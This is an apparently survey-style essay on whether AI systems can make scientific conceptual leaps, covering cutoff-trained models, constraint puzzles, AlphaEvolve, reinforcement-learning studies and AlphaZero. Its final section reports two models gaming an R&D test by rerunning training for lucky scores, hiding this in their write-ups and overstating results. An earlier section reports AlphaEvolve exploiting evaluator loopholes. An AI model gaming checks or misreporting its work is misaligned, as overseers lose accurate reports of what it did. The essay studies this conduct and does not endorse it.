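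- They borrow an idea from science. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a concept from the physics of heat, to tell apart abstract systems that no earlier method could distinguish.
- They invent a concept to solve a particular problem. Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations have solutions that can be written with roots, and this led to the theory of groups.
- They connect fields that seemed unrelated.

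Gangloff thinks being good at one of these probably doesn't make a system good at the others. Current systems do best when a problem specifies what kind of object to find, such as a set with certain properties. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error, searches for such objects and scores them. But Turing had to see that a clerk's routine was worth formalising before anything could be scored.

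This is more useful than asking whether models can make conceptual leaps, because it suggests a separate test for each ability. However, Gangloff's pessimism about the harder abilities assumes that current models only recombine and search among things they have learned, which he acknowledges is a conjecture based on their record so far. He wrote in August 2026, before that autumn's most famous AI proofs.

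### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models can't jump, but they think the reason is that errors cost the models nothing. Their example is Max Planck, who took the first step towards quantum theory in 1900. According to classical physics, the light inside a hot oven has the same average energy at every frequency, namely kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since there is no highest frequency, the total energy would be infinite. Planck assumed instead that matter exchanges energy with light in packets of size hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy at each frequency then becomes

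hν / (exp(hν/kT) − 1)

If a packet is a tenth of kT, this is about 95% of the classical value. If a packet is ten times kT, it is less than 0.05%. High frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total is finite. No bodily sensation suggests that energy comes in packets, so Planck's jump is a good counterexample to the idea that a jump requires a bodily sensation.

Balani and Panda's own explanation is less convincing. They believe Planck gave up the classical assumption because keeping it had become too great a burden. From this they conclude that a system can generate a genuinely new axiom only if larger errors place a greater internal physical burden on it. A language model uses as much energy to write a wrong word as a right one, so nothing forces it to abandon a theory that the evidence contradicts. They also cite an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a Llama model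 with 70 billion parameters answered every question about established physics correctly, but only 17% of questions that were probably outside its training data. Yet its uncertainty about which word to write next was almost the same in both cases.

The history doesn't fit this account very well. In the autumn of 1900, Planck was mainly concerned with new infrared measurements that contradicted the accepted formula for the radiation. He found a formula that matched them, and only then introduced the packets to justify it. So he did have an error signal, but it led him to the formula, not the packets. Balani and Panda themselves note that the formula already fitted the data without the packets.

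Their other example, Ludwig Boltzmann, counts against them. Boltzmann suffered greatly, both professionally and personally, for defending the existence of atoms, and he was right. A system that gave up its beliefs when they harmed it would have stopped believing in atoms.

It's also unclear who used the extra energy in Planck's case, because believing a theory that predicts infinite energy doesn't make a physicist use more. By contrast, an AI system that keeps working until its program passes a test does use more computation when it is wrong, provided that the test detects the mistake. Gamal Eldin's result does show a weakness, since those models didn't detect that the task was beyond them. But the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and recognising ignorance is a different ability from inventing an axiom. Balani and Panda acknowledge that they haven't tested their criterion's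 predictions.

### Giving up the obvious answer

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) measure one part of the jump by testing whether a model can give up its default answer when a stated constraint rules it out.

In their simplest puzzle, a signal passes through three stages. The first and last stages have one state each. The model has to design the middle stage and a shuffle that rearranges that stage's states. The shuffle must not move the state where the signal enters or change where the signal ends up, and doing it twice must return every state to its original place.

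The puzzle adds two requirements, that the shuffle must do something and that the middle stage can have at most three states. The first rules out the obvious design, which has one middle state and a shuffle that does nothing. The entry state can't move, so the shuffle needs two other states to swap, which makes three in total. Of the 25 possible designs with up to four states, three are correct (they differ only in their labels), so a random guess succeeds 12% of the time.

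Shi and colleagues define the obvious answer with a construction from category theory, the mathematical study of structures and the maps between them. For each puzzle, they certified that the obvious answer breaks a requirement and that only one answer is correct, apart from the choice of labels. They created 259 puzzles, many with several hidden stages in a row, and tested fourteen models.

GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted nine of the puzzles several times each. Without the extra requirements, they gave the obvious answer 106 times out of 108. With the requirements, they gave the correct answer 159 times out of 162.

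The fourteen models gave the obvious answer only once in 13,300 attempts at puzzles with the requirements. This figure is less impressive than it seems, because wrong answers also count as avoiding the obvious one. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which answered without reasoning first, almost never gave the obvious answer but broke a rule nearly 99% of the time.

The results show that a system trained to predict the next word doesn't have to continue in the most familiar way. They don't show that a model can invent a theory, because each puzzle specifies what is wrong with the obvious answer, what form the correct answer must take, and how large it can be. For the six smallest of the nine puzzles, a program that tried every possible design needed at most about two seconds per puzzle.

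Einstein had no such list of requirements. He had to work out for himself that he should give up the assumption about straight lines. Shi and colleagues say their test leaves out how a scientist gets from an anomaly to the constraints, how new kinds of answers become available, and how to judge a theory before anyone knows whether it is right. Zahavy's argument is mostly about the first two.

### Trying many assumptions at once

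Brown thinks that running many models could help with choosing which assumption to drop. General relativity needed only a few empirical facts, and he believes there was a limited number of ideas to try. Researchers could tell one model to treat the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as highly significant, tell another to abandon the idea that distant events can be simultaneous, and see how far each gets. When Patel suggested something similar to Nielsen, Nielsen agreed that science has to keep many research programmes alive for a long time, because nobody can tell in advance which one will succeed. Zahavy's paper contains a related idea, that machines may need strong convictions about how the world should be, like Kepler's belief that the Sun belonged at the centre.

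This would not require a model to have Einstein's insight on its first attempt. But Brown's list of ideas looks short partly because we already know which ones worked. Brown also considers general relativity a lucky case, since most of physics needs far more help from experiments. Nielsen is more sceptical of any fixed procedure. He says that science gets stuck precisely where the existing methods don't apply, and that there is "no crank you can turn" there.

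A fair test of Brown's proposal would need models trained without any text about relativity, because any other model could take from its training data which assumptions to drop.

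## Can a model trained only on old texts rediscover later theories?

Several teams have trained language models only on old texts. If one of these models produces a theory that came later, it can't have copied the theory unless later texts slipped into its training data.

### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911, to see if it could come up with general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that today's systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that".

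The computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues published a more detailed "Einstein test" in May 2026. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. An expert committee then picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance which one, and collects everything people knew before it. The testers check that the system learns from nothing else. They also describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, and try not to highlight the clues that turned out to matter. The system can ask for experiments, and a team of experts supplies the data if equipment of the period could have produced it. The attempt ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. To pass, it needs a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

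Formal equivalence is a questionable standard for explanations. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published nearly the same equations as those of special relativity, but he attributed the effects to motion through the ether, a medium thought to carry light. A year later Einstein explained the same effects by changing what it means for two events to be simultaneous. Lorentz's theory would nearly pass a test based on equations alone, so the judges would also have to compare the explanations.

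By 1911, Hassabis's cutoff, Einstein had already published the equivalence principle and his first prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight. The training data could therefore include the jump that Zahavy considers most important, and the model would only have to complete the theory. To test whether a model can make that jump itself, the training data would have to end before late 1907.

Nearly everyone would fail either version of the test. El País' *El test de Einstein* asks what would be left for the rest of us if a machine passed, and recommends that we resign ourselves to being ordinary. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that matching him would be a sign of superintelligence, not general intelligence. This is a fair criticism of Hassabis, who defines general intelligence as the full range of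 human cognitive abilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

If a model trained only on old texts rediscovered a later theory, it would refute the claim that no generative model can create a new explanation. A failure wouldn't support Deutsch much, because almost everyone who has ever lived would fail too, including people he regards as universal explainers.

### Machina Mirabilis

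The best-known attempt is Machina Mirabilis, by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a language model only on text from before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum theory and both theories of relativity. He described experiments that had led physicists to these theories and asked the model to explain the results.

Philip Ball covered the project in a 2026 feature for *Nature*, which 张 (2026) summarises in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The model mostly failed. It wrote plausibly about physics but seemed to be imitating old books without grasping how the phenomena were related. Its most interesting answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model suggested that the light breaks up into many independent pulses.

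This sounds a little like Einstein's explanation of 1905, that light carries energy in packets of size hν. But Einstein's idea has a consequence that can be checked:

energy of the fastest electrons = hν − W

W is the energy needed to get an electron out of the metal. For sodium it is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light has about 3.1, so it can free an electron with 0.8 to spare. A packet of red light has only about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons, however bright it is. "Independent pulses" doesn't connect energy with colour. The phrase also may not be new, because in 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the recently discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether. His explanation could well have been in the training data of a model trained on the physics of the 1890s.

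Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which supplies a large part of the conceptual leap, and the model still made no progress. This makes the result hard to use as support for Zahavy, who thinks models can't make the leap but are good at working out its consequences.

A simpler explanation is that the model was very weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared it, under the name GPT-1900, with other cutoff-trained models. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science exams (which have nothing to do with Chollet's ARC puzzles, despite sharing the name ARC):

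| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
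| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. On the harder set, Hla's model did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old-text models, since the questions are in modern English and some are about things nobody knew in 1900. But a model at this level would probably fail to rediscover quantum theory whether or not Popper and Deutsch are right.

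### Too little to read

There may not be enough old text to train a bigger model, which would be the obvious remedy. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, while Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's tokens come from Harvard's library books, and only 70 million come from the Royal Society's scientific papers.

Hoffmann's formula gives a rough idea of the limit. Even an infinitely large network that read those 54 billion tokens once would have a loss of

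1.69 + 410.7 / (54 billion)^0.28 ≈ 2.10

which is worse than the 1.99 of DeepMind's Gopher in 2021. The numbers in the formula come from modern text, and reading the same books several times helps somewhat, but more parameters alone won't produce a strong model from this collection. With a trillion tokens, the limit would fall to about 1.87.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. In April, the team planned to follow it with a model at the level of GPT-3. They think they can collect a trillion tokens, which they estimated would be enough to match the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but ChatGPT in 2022 didn't discover any theories either, even though it was trained on text from across the web.

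Computers also transcribe much old text poorly. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which should not be in the training data.

The training language is also a handicap. Planck, Lorentz and Einstein published much of their most important work in German, but all the models in the table whose training data stops before the First World War learned from English text. An English-only model with a 1905 cutoff would learn the physics of the day largely from secondhand accounts.

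*Chronologic* (2026) tests models on questions about the past, such as what an American encyclopedia of 1897 would have said on a subject. The chat version of talkie, which was trained only on old texts, scored 22.6 on this kind of knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scored 98.2. Talkie did better on fidelity to the date, scoring 87.7 to Gemini's 76.7, but researchers who want a capable model still have to use one whose training data includes relativity.

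Levine and colleagues saw one small sign of generalisation. They showed talkie a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. One example program encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. When asked for a program to decode the message, the model correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign. All its successes were one-line programs or slight changes to the examples, but the success rate rose slowly as the models grew. Since digital computers didn't exist in 1930, this is some evidence that a model can learn to use an idea that is missing from its training data, provided it is shown the idea first.

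### Text from the future

Levine and colleagues wanted talkie to contain no information about events after 1930. But an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to Ball's feature, the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

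Later text gets into the training data when a library has recorded the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues also had to remove ownership stamps and web addresses. TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training texts supposedly end in 1875, sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

Modern knowledge can also leak in when developers teach a model to hold a conversation, because they usually use a modern model to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's answers, and talkie also trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues admit that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour more modern. Luo and colleagues were stricter and took their example answers from old documents. A program rejected any answer containing words that weren't in the source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

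To check a cutoff, both teams measured how poorly the model predicts descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 events and found that talkie's predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. This shows that most of the later text is absent from its training data. But an average can't rule out a single lecture on gravity with a modern preface, and one such page might be enough to reveal general relativity.

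If later physics leaked into Hla's training data, that would make any success by his model suspicious, but it can't explain the model's failure, because the leak would have made the task easier.

### Clues chosen with hindsight

Hla's prompts contained a different kind of leak. Physicists in 1900 had a long list of things they couldn't explain, and Hla selected the few that later led to great theories. He also had to supply some of the facts, since Philipp Lenard only established in 1902 that brighter light frees more electrons from a metal without making them faster. Nielsen's examples of Mercury and the Pioneer spacecraft suggest that knowing which anomaly needs a new theory is a large part of discovering one.

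Documents from the period would make fairer prompts. In April 1900 Lord Kelvin gave a lecture about two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and the other was a rule about how molecules share energy, which gave wrong values for the heat that gases can store. Special relativity later resolved the first problem and quantum theory the second, but Kelvin didn't know this. Testers could mix his lecture with other problems raised at the time that turned out to have ordinary explanations, and see which ones the model pursues.

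Hindsight also affects grading. A grader who knows about photons will notice the phrase "independent pulses" but may overlook many equally vague answers that don't resemble any later theory. One safeguard is to write the marking scheme before reading the answers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) asks AI agents to rediscover the results of existing papers, and divides each paper's main finding into smaller discoveries that graders can look for separately. This limits generous readings but may penalise a good theory that differs from the published one.

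Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of stating the right theory on each attempt. After a million attempts, there is a 63% chance that it has stated the theory at least once. Any physicist today could pick out the right answer, but she would be doing the criticism for the model, using a century of results. Harel's protocol avoids this by making the system decide when it has finished and counting a wrong answer as a failure.

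### Disguising the question

Because models trained only on old texts are weak, some researchers use stronger models and hide what the question is about. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) originally planned *AInstein* to turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual terminology. The current version uses 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. A language model reads each paper's abstract and describes the problem without the solution. A second model proposes a solution and revises it in response to criticism, some of it from another model.

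When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the solver, another model judged more than 70% of the proposals feasible and complete, but at most about 19% matched the published solution. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that the models solve problems instead of recalling answers. They may be right, but nobody built or ran the solutions, so the numbers would look the same if many of the proposals sounded good but didn't work. Twenty human experts also judged which solutions would solve the problem, and they preferred the models' solutions to published ones in 73.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. However, the experts often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

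The individual cases are more informative. One problem was how to store branching data, such as a family tree, in a type of network that recalls whole patterns from fragments. Two models independently found the published solution of using hyperbolic geometry, where space grows fast enough to fit all the branches. Another problem was how to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. The published solution adapted a technique from computer chips, which predict the next instruction and start on it early. Both models missed this and suggested ordinary improvements, such as storing results for reuse.

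Mishra and colleagues conclude that models do well with familiar methods and fail when the answer requires an analogy from a distant field. This resembles the second of Gangloff's routes to new concepts, by which Kolmogorov and Sinai borrowed entropy from physics. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can match conference papers, which seldom contain conceptual leaps. The model also starts from a problem that somebody else has recognised and stated clearly. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the papers may have been public before the models' training ended.

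*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a more thorough disguise. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival accounts reinterprets the evidence in three historical cases and two invented ones. In one case, distant exploding stars look faint either because the universe's expansion is speeding up or because grey dust dims them. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless label, it was right 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

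The paper infers that the model was recalling history instead of judging, but two results complicate this a little. The model chose correctly between Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether every time, even without names, presumably because it recognised the equations. Relativity may therefore be almost impossible to disguise from a model that has read about it. On the invented cases, which have no history to recall, removing the names reduced accuracy from 83% to 25%. So the names also carry meaning that helps with reasoning, and a person judging a theory about "quantity A" and "quantity B" might do badly too.

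Another way to test a strong model is to invent the physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes this approach, with tests registered in advance, two judges for the answers and a human audit. Old texts can't leak the laws of a newly invented world. But a person had to think of those laws, so the answer probably consists of ideas that physicists already have, as with the ARC puzzles.

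### What would settle it

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 couldn't solve open problems in mathematics, but newer language models solved some within a few years. Machina Mirabilis is much weaker than GPT-3.5, and few people expected a small model trained on old texts to discover quantum theory, even with well-chosen hints. Its failure to do so doesn't show that larger models would fail.

We would learn more from a series of models with the same cutoff and increasing size than from any single model. If the larger models got further, for example by identifying the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity and then proposing that free fall is unaccelerated motion, that would support the scaling view even if none of them completed general relativity. If their physics became steadily more fluent but these steps never appeared, the doubters would have better evidence than they have now. The shortage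 of old text limits how far such a series can be scaled. Program-generated exercises with automatically checkable answers might make up for some of the shortage, since a model can practise algebra and logic on them without learning any history.

Testers would also need to try several discoveries, because a single success could be due to luck or to later text leaking into the training data. Training texts that stop in 1930 already cover relativity and quantum mechanics, but Levine and colleagues suggest testing models trained on them with Turing's 1936 theory of computation, the helicopter and the photocopier. Turing's theory is the best of the three tests of conceptual leaps, because the two inventions could be new uses of known mechanisms.

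The grading should reward explanation. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks or principles. It gives AI examples of the first two but puts a question mark under the third, which includes general relativity. A model that found Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot oven would have made a discovery of the second kind, and it would need to find the idea behind the formula to make one of the third. In Ball's feature, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiments, also wants to judge AI systems by the simplicity and range of their theories as well as by their predictions. He doesn't think current models can infer general laws from sparse data. But he considers an AI's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 a real conceptual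 advance, because the system introduced small new abstractions.

Harel and his colleagues propose a second stage of their test that avoids old books altogether. Researchers would give the strongest available model everything people know today and a problem that nobody has solved. The answer can't leak because it doesn't exist yet, and the graders have no hindsight. But the graders also have no known answer to compare with the model's, so they need some other way to tell whether it is right.

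## Do search and automatic testing add up to conjecture and criticism?

For some problems, a computer can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. For example, it can run a program against a set of tests or check every line of a proof. Many of today's strongest AI systems generate many candidate answers and keep those that pass an automatic check, called a verifier. This looks a lot like Popper's conjecture and criticism, but a follower of Deutsch can reply that the most important criticism happened earlier, when a person decided what the verifier should check.

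### How AlphaEvolve works

Suppose you want to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A simple program can start with random lines, add or remove one at a time, and keep any change that improves the score. It often gets stuck on a messy arrangement that no single change improves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to explain the main idea behind Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve: change a program that draws the lines instead of the lines themselves. A short program can produce the best arrangement, even though it has 175 lines.

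AlphaEvolve works like this:

1. A person writes a simple starting program, some instructions, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model rewrites parts of them.
4. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
5. The best correct versions join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

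*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also takes account of variety, for example in the programs' length and complexity. This keeps the search from settling on one approach too early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4-by-4 matrix consists of four 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The saving compounds for larger matrices, which can be split into blocks repeatedly. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, applying the new method at each split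 takes about 12% fewer multiplications than applying Strassen's.

The 48-multiplication method came from a numerical search rather than directly from the language model. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started from a minimal program and designed much of that search over 15 rounds of changes, including how it begins and what it penalises. Anyone can confirm the method by multiplying out the algebra.

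Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others.

### Who criticises the test?

AlphaEvolve guesses and eliminates errors, as Popper said scientists do. The language model reads the earlier programs and the user's advice before it changes anything, so its guesses aren't blind. Some extra randomness still helps. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding occasional suggestions from a cheaper, weaker model could produce better results than using the best model alone, perhaps because the two models tend to try different things.

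Some of the results even have a modest form of what Deutsch calls reach. One problem concerns a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and a line that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored each program on many primes at once, so a trick that suited only one prime earned little. The system found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and its size is at most

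p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. Earlier work had established the first two terms, so the improvement is small. Another Google system proved the formula, and a third turned the proof into one that a computer could check. To get programs that generalise, the team showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small cases, and found that less data led to more fundamental ideas.

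Unlike a scientist, AlphaEvolve can't question its evaluator. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a thousand points, the search may find a function that is positive at those points and negative in between. Georgiev and colleagues saw the search exploit loopholes of this kind, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Within the loop, such a function counts as a success because it gets a high score. The mathematicians had to notice the mistake and design a better test. Deutsch says that the goals of a search for knowledge must themselves be open to criticism, and here all of that criticism came from people.

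A second system could improve the evaluators, but somebody would have to write the score it used to judge them. People face the same regress, since no physicist has a final test for all other tests. They criticise one standard by appealing to others, in words, and a language model can write that kind of criticism too. But the criticism would have no effect in AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve selects programs only by their scores.

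### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

AlphaEvolve does not change the language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the whole discovery process takes place while the model is in use, without any training on the problem. Reinforcement learning does change the model, because it applies a similar check during training. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or, as Pachocki thinks, brings out abilities it already has.

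To study this, they compare a model before and after training with a measure called pass@k. The model gets *k* attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them is correct. If a model has made *n* attempts and *c* were correct, the estimate is the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

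Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 10% of its attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of its attempts and the second on none. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%, because the untrained model was nearly certain to solve both problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solves only the first.

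Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
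| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given enough attempts, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a well-known American competition. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model sets the limit on what the trained one can do.

Some of the untrained model's successes might be lucky guesses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easiest to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the seven remaining problems that the untrained model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts, at least five had an attempt with correct reasoning. The results were similar for programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

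The results are a little less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. A model trained with one of the other algorithms solved 69.7% of the 821 problems within 256 attempts, about five more problems than the untrained model did. Yue and colleagues tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result.

They did find one way past the limit. A small model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the same model without that training, however many attempts both had. But the same question then applies to the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, because it had itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning.

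Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied a few weeks later that longer training does extend a model's abilities. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried. Sun and colleagues' model also learned to solve robot-sorting puzzles that it had always failed before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) also contradicts the paper that Liu and colleagues were answering.

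A curriculum, which is a sequence of problems that starts easy and gets harder, might help a model learn to solve hard problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. But it will solve a quarter of two-step problems, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to work with. If practice on these raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem on 36% of its attempts.

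Whether this model gained an ability depends on how many attempts one allows. It could already do every step, so training only made a rare success common, but that took it from practically never solving such problems to solving them regularly. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with an astronomical number of attempts. Similarly, a student who learns to write proofs already knew the alphabet, so she could in principle have written any of them before.

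Yue and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about what a few hundred steps of training did to models of that size, but they don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues think the limit they found comes partly from the model's earlier training. Language has so many possible continuations that a model needs that training to produce anything sensible, but attempts that depart from it mostly turn into nonsense and earn no reward. Board-game programs that started from random play had no such training, and they improved until they played better than any human.

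### Chess ideas that grandmasters lacked

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for concepts that human players didn't have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and require that one player can pass it to another to help them with a task.

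The team compared the network's internal activity during the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activity during worse ones, and searched for simple patterns that separated the two. They kept a pattern as a concept only if it contained information absent from the network's activity on human games and could be taught to another AI program. Then they collected chess positions that illustrated each concept.

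Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, first tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions and finally tried new ones. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42%, and from 38 to 44%. Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the last increase is one extra correct answer. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and there was no comparison group, so the players may partly have been getting used to AlphaZero's style.

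The individual positions are more convincing than the averages. In one, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempts the opponent to drive it back with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the opposing king's defences, so a queen sacrifice several moves later gains a lasting advantage, whereas it would otherwise lose. Chess players already knew about provoking pawns, but Schut and colleagues think the planned queen sacrifice may be new. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first round and two of four in the last.

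On the strict version of Deutsch's argument, any knowledge in a program's output came from its data, its designers or its users. AlphaZero is a good counterexample, because it learned things about chess that nobody had given it. Deutsch could reply that this knowledge, like the knowledge in a wolf's genes, isn't explanatory. AlphaZero stored its ideas as patterns of activity and could not put them into words. A grandmaster, not AlphaZero, explained that the bishop move is clever because it provokes the pawn and spoils Black's plan. AlphaZero's ideas also mostly combine familiar ones in ways that break players' rules of thumb, so Boden would probably call them combinational or exploratory.

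AlphaZero also differs greatly from a language model. It did not learn from human games, so it had no human habits to overcome, and every game ended with an indisputable result. It could play as many games as its computers allowed, whereas a physicist may wait years for one experiment. The study therefore supports the claim that a trained network can hold concepts people lack, but it provides little evidence about whether training on human texts would produce such concepts.

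### Inventing a training method

Machine learning research is an intermediate case. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but somebody has to think of the method, and each test is expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI models can invent such methods. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access.

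On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, contrary to Fable 5's claim.

Both models also found a loophole: they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so even if a method does nothing, the best of 20 runs will typically beat the average by almost two standard deviations. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. The transcripts show that both models recognised that a high score was misleading, which AlphaEvolve couldn't do, but they exploited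 the weakness anyway. The ability to criticise a test therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will act on the criticism.

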